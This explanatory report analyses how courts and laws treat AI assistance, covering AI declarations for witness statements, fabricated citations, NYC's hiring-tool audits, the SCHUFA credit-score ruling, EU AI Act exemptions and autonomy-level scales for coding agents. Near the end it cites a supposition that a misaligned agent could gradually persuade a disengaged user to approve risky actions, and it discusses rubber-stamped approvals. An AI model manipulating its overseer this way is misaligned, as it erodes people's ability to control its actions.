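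The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought grammar and spelling corrections were acceptable in trial statements if they didn't change the meaning. It was also concerned about the declaration, telling Legal Futures that AI may have produced the documents a witness relies on. For example, a claimant might refresh her memory of an accident by reading an AI-written summary of her emails. Her solicitor could then truthfully declare that AI had not generated the statement, even though the summary had influenced what she remembered.

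### From "rephrasing" to "influenced"

On 30 June 2026, the Council published an update on its consultation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Respondents largely agreed that lawyers' existing professional duties were enough for pleadings and legal arguments, but were divided over witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that some feared AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were hard to see. The working group pointed out that many of these concerns were not new, and that cross-examination and signed statements of truth might already deal with them.

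The final report came out at the end of October 2026, with 15 recommendations. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result, not the tool (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The declaration would not prevent anyone from using any particular tool (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026).

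| Document | February 2026 proposal | October 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings and legal arguments | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No AI declaration; existing professional duties apply |
| Trial statement by a witness of fact | Lawyer declares that AI did not generate or rephrase the evidence | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence its substance |
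| Expert report | Expert explains all but administrative uses and names the tools | Expert declares AI influence on substance, in enough detail for others to test it |

The new wording partly resolves the problem with grammar corrections. Changing "come" to "came" doesn't affect the substance of the evidence, so the witness could still sign the declaration. She could not honestly sign it if she had accepted the change to "attacked". But the working group's stated purpose was still to ensure that evidence is in the witness's own words, and the new test seems to let software replace every one of those words if the substance stays the same.

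"Influenced" is also broader than "rephrasing" in one respect, because AI can influence a statement without writing any of it. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* feared that even routine preparation and research could count. The test might therefore cover the claimant who relied on an AI summary of her emails. That makes it more relevant to the risk than the February version, but less clear, since few people can tell what influenced their memory.

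Having the witness make the declaration also creates a practical difficulty. The solicitor usually prepares the statement, and the witness may not know what the solicitor's software did to it. The February version at least directed the question to the person who prepared the statement. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which would have to turn the recommendations into a practice direction, could solve this by asking both the solicitor and the witness to sign.

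A criminal appeal that September, *R v Gibson*, shows why the working group worried about wording. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, saying that the aim was to get the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Dolan and Hill (2026) recount in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the result drew on what the victim had said but read like advocacy. The appeal court found that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually described, but it called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

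A rule against only invented facts might have allowed this statement, because the main change was in emphasis and tone, whereas a ban on rephrasing would have prohibited it. But Dolan and Hill argue that the real issue was the officer's corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. A human ghostwriter could have produced the same speech. In 2013, English judges were already criticising witness statements that contained argument, and that objection applies whether a person or AI wrote the argument.

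AI can also affect testimony when there is no document to attach a declaration to. In another criminal case, the main prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination and had a list of likely questions and suggested answers on their phone. The trial judge stopped the case because he considered this coaching. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). The judges reasoned that coaching normally happens in private, but here the jury could read the whole exchange. The court still wanted all witnesses firmly discouraged from preparing this way.

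The saved exchange let the jury compare the AI's suggestions with the witness's answers, which helped the court more than any classification could have. The same reasoning supports asking lawyers to keep the original interview, so that the other side can compare it with the finished statement.

A declaration makes most sense for expert witnesses. They may legitimately include AI-generated material in a report, and the other side needs to know how they reached their opinion to challenge it. The Civil Justice Council cited a survey by Bond Solon, a training company, in which 20% of 525 experts had used AI in their expert work. It also cited an American case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that one judge has already told experts to be open about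 their AI use, in line with the Council's recommendation.

### What other courts ask lawyers to disclose

Courts elsewhere have been readier to make lawyers disclose their AI use, including in legal arguments. The Civil Justice Council compared several of these courts' rules in its interim report. In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, which includes Dallas, a party must disclose on the first page of a brief if it was "prepared using generative artificial intelligence". The judge may then order the party to identify which parts were prepared that way.

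Judge José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose up front that they used generative AI. They must identify exactly which portions contain its output, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they have verified every citation.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has different AI rules for evidence and argument. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. In written submissions, an author who used AI must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore allows AI in court documents without an advance declaration, though a court may later ask whether the user followed its guidance. Canada's Federal Court, like the Texan court, uses declarations.

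A lawyer who lets her word processor rewrite two clumsy sentences of a brief, and finds her cases with a research tool that summarises them, would face different requirements in different courts. In Dallas she would have to decide whether she had "prepared" the brief using AI, and the passage the Council quotes has no exemption for small edits. Judge Arteaga's order would require her to identify the two sentences, which she may no longer remember. In Sydney she would have to verify her citations and state that she had done so. In London she would only have to put her name to the document and take responsibility for its contents.

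The certificates about citations are the most useful part of these rules because anyone, including the other side, can check a cited case without knowing whether AI wrote the sentence around it. It is less obvious why AI use should trigger the certificate, since lawyers can also misquote cases without AI. In American federal courts, lawyers are already responsible under Rule 11 for the legal claims in everything they sign, as Arteaga acknowledges in the order. A notice about AI may still help a busy judge decide which citations to check first, but only while most briefs don't carry one.

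### A named lawyer instead of a category

Pleadings set out each side's claims, and skeleton arguments summarise the case a lawyer will make at the hearing. The Civil Justice Council proposed that neither needs a further rule about AI if it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. This meant the Council didn't have to settle its disagreement over research tools, because the lawyer is responsible for the document either way.

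The Civil Justice Council reasoned partly that declarations of AI use would soon be unworkable. Its interim report predicted that it would become difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, as software companies build it into legal tools. Declarations might also prompt more questions and delay cases. The Council was also wary of making lawyers name their tools, because that could suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software. The final report rejected a general duty to name them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

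The Council's approach can cover even documents that AI drafts from start to finish. Garfield Law, an English firm, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including the particulars that begin a claim. The profession's regulator licensed it on condition that designated solicitors remain accountable. A rule based on the kind of help AI gives would treat Garfield's documents as a clear case of substantive use, but the Council's approach requires only that a lawyer take responsibility for them, as for any other pleading.

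In *Ayinde*, the leading English judgment on invented citations, the High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using generative AI to write the document, and the court never established exactly where the citations came from. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

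A disclosure rule would have worked badly in both. The barrister's denial would have led to a dispute about her software, when the important fact was that the cases did not exist. The solicitor could truthfully have declared that he had not used AI. The court avoided both problems by holding the lawyers responsible, and it referred them to their regulators. Judges can also order lawyers to pay costs, strike out a case or, at worst, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police.

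However, both lawyers were already responsible for their documents, and both filed false citations anyway. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the ruling, found that professional guidance alone was not enough. Naming a lawyer makes it easier to assign blame afterwards, but it prevents errors only if lawyers expect them to be caught and so check their documents.

Invented citations have continued to appear despite such sanctions. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The count is a weak measure of whether named responsibility works, because the database is worldwide, counts only fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about, and includes many filings by people without lawyers. No one knows how many filings involved AI in total, so a rising count could reflect more use, better detection or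 worse checking.

The total also leaves out subtler mistakes. Dolan and Hill write that AI more often produces real citations that are irrelevant or don't support the party's point. A clerk can tell in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't help. A lawyer could make these errors and still truthfully certify that every case exists, but a lawyer who answers for the whole argument is responsible for them too.

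A lawyer's responsibility for AI work means less when the lawyer can't realistically check it. A Legal Futures blog post objects that AI agents work in the background, so a solicitor may answer for work they had no real way to oversee. Something similar already happens in disclosure, when each side in an English case gives the other its relevant documents. According to the Civil Justice Council, people test and validate the AI that searches the files, but the final search can run without them. The Council saw no pressing need for a declaration for disclosure either, because the parties seemed to be cooperating and it knew of no dispute that had reached a judge.

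That is a reasonable conclusion for now, but it relies on anecdotes, and a party may never learn about a document that the other side's software missed. A lawyer's signature would offer little protection there. A record of how the lawyer tested the search would be more useful because the other side could examine it.

The approach also does not help with people who have no lawyer. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but they have no regulator and no licence to lose, and few can check whether a chatbot's legal citations are real. The Council's interim report acknowledged that a declaration might at least warn the judge, though people could ignore the requirement. It also cautioned against discouraging AI use by people who may have no other source of advice. The Council's working group had no mandate to write rules for people representing themselves, and the final report recommended that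 the Council and the rule committee take up the question urgently.

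## What rulings and audits show about laws that exempt assistive tools

People who apply for a job or a loan rarely see what a tool produced about them, and may not know that anyone used one, whereas a party in court can read the other side's documents and look for mistakes. Several laws protect applicants by regulating tools that make decisions, but exempt tools that only prepare or assist, so that an employer doesn't have to audit its calendar software, for example. Someone must therefore judge how much a tool contributed to a decision that, on paper, a person made. Auditors have examined how this works in New York, and the EU's highest court has ruled on a similar question about credit scores.

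### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to give employers a "simplified output" about people, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the employer may then use the tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public and notified candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

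The department's 2023 rule narrowed "substantially assist", which could otherwise cover almost any score a recruiter looks at, to three situations. The law firm Perkins Coie lists them: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 30% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 35% each. The law doesn't apply, although the score could decide between two candidates who did equally well on everything else. If the employer raises the score's weight to 36% and lowers the others to 32% each, the law applies. This test is clear for an employer with written weights. But a recruiter who glances at a score, reads the CV and forms an impression has no weights to compare, so the employer can describe her reasoning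 in whichever way is convenient.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers followed the law. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, each less than 5% of the sample.

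An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to publish or file its reasons. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and they didn't conclude from the missing audits that almost every employer was breaking the law.

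The study's compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The rate would be 100% if only the 18 employers that posted audits used covered tools, but 9% if 200 employers did. A missing audit isn't evidence that an employer was exempt, since the employer may never have considered whether the law applied.

The audits that employers did post are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results could have decided that the law didn't cover their tools.

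*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, points to another weakness. The city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Audits may also omit some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the published results disclose this. Two audits of the same tool could therefore follow the rules and reach different results.

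The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. For 32 companies, the city department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's compliance reviews as inaccurate.

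The difference between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city's reviews were unreliable. It doesn't show how many employers in New York break the law, because the auditors reviewed only 32 companies and counted potential cases, not proven ones. The figures also don't show how much of the difference came from the vague definition and how much from careless checking. A clearer definition would help only with the first problem.

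The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department's website invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, but applicants can't report a tool they don't know about. Employers that mention their software may therefore be the most likely to draw complaints.

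The city government has a similar problem with its own tools. A later state audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), noted that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI systems they used. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and there is no way to tell which from a self-reported list.

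### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also has a rule whose coverage depends on how much a machine contributed to a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, except when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that its software only informs a decision somebody else makes.

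SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payments, and lenders use the scores to assess loan applications. A lender refused a loan to a consumer, known in the case as OQ, because of a SCHUFA score, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

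OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice answered that it could be.

The judges split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The second was easily met, since SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. For the first, the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a number about a person. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse applicants "in almost all cases", so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.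 Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that classifying the score as a decision depended heavily on this factual finding.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would owe OQ an explanation but know little more than the score, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would owe no explanation. Treating the score as a decision requires SCHUFA to explain it.

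The ruling therefore applies when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman notes that both the credit agency and the lender then have to comply with Article 22. The court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to consider whether a German exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons, and did not itself rule the scoring illegal.

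This test is more relevant to the risk than New York's weights. Suppose a New York employer officially gives a score slightly less weight than the interview, but rejects 97 of every 100 candidates with low scores. A reviewer would look at the official weights under the city's rule, but at the 97 rejections under the reasoning in SCHUFA. An outsider with access to the records could count those rejections, whatever the employer called its tool.

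But the count wouldn't prove that anyone relied on the score, even if decisions closely matched it. A loan officer who never saw the score might have refused the same people because their incomes were too low. The judges also set no threshold for "strongly", and they accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of lenders' habits without measuring them. The ruling is authoritative on what Article 22 means when lenders follow a score, but it doesn't establish how many lenders do so.

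SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not be able to see. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another treats the same score as one item in a long file, the score may count as a decision at the first bank but only as preparation for one at the second.

### The four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, tries to settle the classification before anyone uses the tool. It imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many of those for hiring, credit, public benefits and courts. Article 6(3) lets the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, exempt one that would otherwise be high-risk if it is intended for any of four purposes:

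- a narrow procedural task, such as putting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a text someone has drafted;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

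The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions could qualify under the third exemption, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these categories. Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, and the provider doesn't have to assess separately whether the system is risky. However, the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, and in light of the Act's general requirement that an exempt system must not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Providers therefore have to consider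 a system's effect on decisions as well as its category.

Adding a person to approve the results doesn't exempt a system, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with high-risk status. This seems sensible, since otherwise a company could escape the rules by adding an "approve" button that people may click by habit.

The second exemption raises the same difficulty as publishers' exemptions for editing. The Commission would exempt a tool that makes a finished decision clearer, provided the tool doesn't change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. But the provider classifies the tool by its intended purpose before selling it, so the tool would stay exempt even if it once reworded a decision so that missing evidence became a finding against a benefits applicant.

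Recital 61 of the Act excludes courts' "purely ancillary administrative activities" from the high-risk category if they don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself a rule. Unlike California's distinction, which depends on whether a judge is acting in an adjudicative role, the recital's exclusion depends on the effect on a case, so it probably wouldn't cover a calendar tool that ranks cases by urgency.

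### Sorting applications by completeness, then by fit

Suppose a hospital group with offices in New York and Rotterdam receives 500 applications for a ward manager job. It buys one tool that first finds applications with missing documents, then ranks the rest by how well they fit the job description.

A first step that only returns incomplete job applications for applicants to fix is probably exempt in the EU. The Commission describes almost the same step for visa applications as a narrow procedural task. But the software could run the same check for missing documents and reject incomplete applications, or return them after the deadline. An applicant whose nursing licence was a blurry scan that the software couldn't read would then lose her chance of the job, although nobody had judged her ability.

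The second step is much easier to classify under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Employment* lists tools that score or rank candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override them. Ranking people by fit also evaluates them personally, so it would count as profiling, which rules out an exemption.

| What the tool does | EU AI Act | New York's Local Law 144 | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
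| Returns incomplete forms for correction | Probably exempt | Probably not covered | Probably not a decision |
| Rejects incomplete forms automatically | Probably high-risk | Covered if the check uses AI or similar methods | Probably a decision |
| Ranks by fit, as one factor among several | High-risk | Covered only if it outweighs or overrules the others | Depends on how strongly recruiters rely on it |
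| Ranks by fit, and recruiters read only the top 30 | High-risk | Probably covered | Probably a decision for those below 30th |

The three laws differ partly because they depend on different facts. The AI Act starts from what the provider intends the tool to do, New York's law from how the employer weighs the output, and the ruling in SCHUFA from what happens to people who receive a low score. The hospital controls how it weighs the output and what happens to people with low scores, but not what the provider intends. If it bought the tool only for the completeness check and later switched on the ranking, its duties in New York could change without any change to the software.

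Under the Commission's draft, connected modules are assessed as a whole when their joint output influences a decision, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing a ranking system into small procedural pieces. When one tool combines the completeness check with the ranking, the check could stay exempt only if it were separable and didn't feed into the ranking. The same principle applies to agents, which often combine many small steps that might each look procedural on their own.

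Two of the Commission's hiring examples are hard to reconcile. It exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but treats as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases using criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "ten years of intensive care" also gets a list of matching people, and can miss a qualified candidate whose experience the software recorded wrongly. The Commission could distinguish the tools by whether the software or the recruiter makes the match, though with modern search tools both do some of the matching.

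The page also calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks. This may be only a typo, and the tool might well meet both conditions. But a provider must state which condition applies and why, so the categories need to be distinct enough for the regulator to tell them apart.

### Whether companies should classify their own tools

In both New York and the EU, the regulated company is the first to decide whether a tool is exempt. The main argument for this is that it spares companies and regulators unnecessary work. A small company that sells interview-scheduling software shouldn't need the same documentation and oversight as one that ranks candidates. If a regulator had to approve every scheduling tool, companies would wait longer and the regulator would have less time to review tools that rank candidates. The company also knows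 best what its product is meant to do.

The argument against letting a company classify its own tool is that the company benefits from an exemption. If it wrongly treats a harmless tool as high-risk, it pays for unnecessary paperwork, whereas if it wrongly exempts a harmful one, most of the harm falls on applicants who may never know. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, many organisations have looked to the EU exemptions as a possible way to avoid high-risk status. Companies are entitled to use an exemption that fits, so this isn't evidence of dishonesty, but it does mean regulators should expect companies to classify borderline tools as exempt.

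The AI Act deals with this better than New York's law, which gives job applicants no record to look up. Under the Act, the provider must describe the system's purpose, explain why it would normally be high-risk, identify the exemption and explain why the tool doesn't profile people. It must keep this assessment available for the authorities and register the system in an EU database, where a hospital considering the scheduling tool could look up the exemption before buying it. An authority can overrule the classification, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

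Companies have already tried to remove part of that record. The German AI association KIBV (2026) supported a proposal to end registration for exempt systems. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments, the EU kept the duty but reduced the information that companies must enter. This seems a reasonable compromise if the entries still contain enough for an outsider to question an exemption. Registering a scheduling tool is a small burden compared with meeting all the high-risk requirements, and without a register, researchers in Europe would lack a denominator, as Wright and colleagues did.

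The register will still have gaps because it covers only systems whose providers accept that the systems fall within a high-risk area and then claim an exemption. A provider that decides its product was never in such an area has no exemption to register. The European Commission has tried to limit this in its draft guidance on general principles, under which a disclaimer excluding high-risk uses isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes those uses.

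The guidance was due by 2 February 2026, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, and *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

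It is also too early to know whether companies will classify their systems honestly. A July amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as hiring, credit and courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until these rules apply, there will be no enforcement record comparable to New York's.

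Once the rules apply, authorities could learn a lot by checking a random sample of the exempt systems. Reading the provider's assessment would show whether its reasoning was plausible, but not whether the tool influenced anyone. To test for influence, an authority could give the same cases to two groups of the tool's users, show its output to only one group, and compare their decisions. If the decisions differed much, it would be hard to describe the tool as merely preparatory.

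## What theories of autonomy levels can and cannot classify

Under the hiring and credit laws, software either counts as making a decision or it doesn't. Engineers have described the division of control more finely since the 1970s, using *autonomy levels*, ranks on a scale from full human control to full machine control. Rule-makers could use such a scale to require, for example, a log at one level and a person's approval at another. But people would have to agree on a system's level, and the levels would have to track something that matters.

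### The main scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers share control of underwater vehicles during tasks such as finding and recovering objects. Their ten levels became the best-known scale. In the wording that later became standard, the computer:

1. offers no help;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
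4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a lost instrument from the seabed. At level 4, the computer recommends a grip and the operator moves the arm. At level 5, the arm grips once she agrees, and at level 6, it grips unless she objects within, say, ten seconds. If she stops paying attention, the arm stays still at level 5 but grips at level 6.

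The ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. They leave out how the computer found the instrument and which camera images it showed the operator. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An undersea vehicle might then rate high for scanning the seabed but low for choosing a grip. The three researchers wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Designers would first consider the effects on the operator, including her workload and any complacency or loss of skill, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

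SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving features from 0 to 5 to give carmakers and regulators a common vocabulary. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also works only in certain conditions, but it can bring the car to safety without the driver. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could.

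Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement, and their five user roles follow from this definition.

| Level and user's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Direct everything and call on the agent for help |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
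| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, request changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Supply missing passwords, help when the agent gets stuck and approve consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Neighbouring levels can look similar in practice. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent would choose a casual, bullet-pointed format and ask her only to confirm it.

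Feng and colleagues want developers to choose a level of autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise whenever the model improves. They consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, except in closed environments and in work so complex that a person's involvement would introduce errors.

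### Fixing one bug in three phases

Suppose a programmer at an online shop finds that customers who use a discount code pay sales tax twice. She asks a coding agent to help her fix the bug.

At first she works alongside the agent. They agree on a plan, and she searches the checkout code for the fault while the agent writes a test that reproduces the error. The agent doesn't need permission for each line of the test, and tells her when it has finished.

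Then she gets busy and hands over the whole job. The agent works out a fix and proposes one edit at a time, waiting for her approval before making each one. After a dozen approvals, she switches to a setting that lets it edit the code and run the tests without asking. She watches its progress on a second screen, where she can still interrupt it and give it a new instruction.

| Phase | Ten levels (1978) | Five user roles (2025) |
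|---|---|---|
| She edits alongside the agent | 7 for the agent's test | 2, collaborator |
| She approves each step | 5 | 4, approver |
| She watches | 7 | 5 by what she does, lower by what she could do |

When she moves from the first phase to the second, autonomy rises from 2 to 4 on the user-role scale, because the agent now does the planning, but falls from 7 to 5 on the older scale, because the agent now has to wait before acting. Both classifications are reasonable, since the user-role scale mainly tracks who directs the work and the older scale tracks who authorises an action. But a company that required "more oversight at higher autonomy" would have to tighten its controls in the second phase if it used the user-role scale, and could relax them if it used the older one.

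The second phase is also hard to place on the user-role scale alone. Approvers are at level 4, yet Feng and colleagues write that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. At level 1, too, an agent that suggests an action waits for approval before taking it. The difference between the two levels is probably who does the planning. If so, two programmers could click through the same fifty approval prompts, one at level 1 because she wrote the plan herself and the other at level 4 because the agent wrote it.

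In the third phase, the programmer behaves like an observer, but she can redirect the agent whenever she likes. A level 5 agent gives its user no control except an off-switch. Whether the phase counts as level 5 therefore depends on whether it is classified by her behaviour or by the software's controls.

### One level for several functions

In the second phase of the bug fix, the agent reads the files it needs, diagnoses the fault and chooses a remedy without asking. It needs approval only to edit. This arrangement, Level 5 on the 1978 scale, can be less safe than it sounds. The programmer has the final say, but she may be approving a tidy edit based on a diagnosis she never checked. If the agent has blamed the wrong function, she may not be able to tell from the approval prompt.

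Rating the four functions separately would expose this problem, but it would also make rules more complicated. With five levels for each function, there are 625 combinations, and a rule-maker can't write requirements for all of them. Rating only the functions that a rule is about would be more practical. For example, a rule against leaking customer data could cover only what the agent reads and sends, and not how it plans.

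The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) makes the most thorough case against autonomy levels and recommends that the US Department of Defense (DoD) abandon them. The board advises the Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many DoD-funded studies of autonomy levels and found the levels counterproductive for designing drones and other unmanned vehicles.

One reason was that a vehicle can be at several levels at once. A drone might fly itself between two points while a person decides what it should photograph, and the division of control may change again when it lands. The task force also thought the armed services had misused Sheridan's taxonomy. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the services turned his levels into development milestones. Engineers then concentrated on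 adding functions to the machine and neglected the people who had to work with it.

The task force gave examples of what happens when designers overlook those people. The extra data from Predator drones increased the number of analysts by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol.

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly to a person or a computer instead of using autonomy levels. Designers would examine the allocation for each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. They would also consider trade-offs, such as the one between software's performance in expected conditions and its ability to adapt to surprises.

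The board's Predator figures show that autonomy can create work for people, but not that thinking in levels caused the problem. The board was also advising designers, who need much more detail than a regulator deciding which systems require an inspection, so a rule could still use a level as a threshold. But the observation that one system can be at two levels at once doesn't depend on any data, and it makes a rule about "the system's level" incomplete unless the rule specifies the function and the moment.

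### Levels that change during a task

The programmer went through three autonomy levels in one afternoon without changing the agent's model, so her employer couldn't have learned from a product label how much she was supervising the agent at any given time.

SAE handles this problem by classifying the feature in use instead of the whole vehicle, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Agent software could do something similar by recording which permission setting was active for each tool call. An employer could then require a second person to review any code that the agent wrote while its user was only watching. This would work for the bug fix, where the settings are distinct, but less well for the first phase, in which the programmer and the agent each control part of the job at the same time.

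Even the active setting doesn't show what the user does. The level during the second phase would be the same whether the programmer read every proposed edit or pressed "yes" while talking on the phone. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping". They add that a misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions.

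A scale based on design would also have missed what decided the SCHUFA case, which was how closely lenders followed the scores in practice.

Classifying the design still makes sense because a regulator can inspect software before its release, and a company controls which buttons its product has but not how carefully customers read. SAE also classifies by design, so a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 feature is misusing it, and the feature remains Level 2. This approach seems fair for approving a product, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a person will catch the product's mistakes. That depends on facts such as how often users approve requests without reading them.

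The scales also work poorly when a second AI approves the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, but they define the user as whoever made the original request, which excludes a reviewing model. The programmer would count as something close to an observer whether the reviewer blocked half of the agent's actions or there were no reviewer at all.

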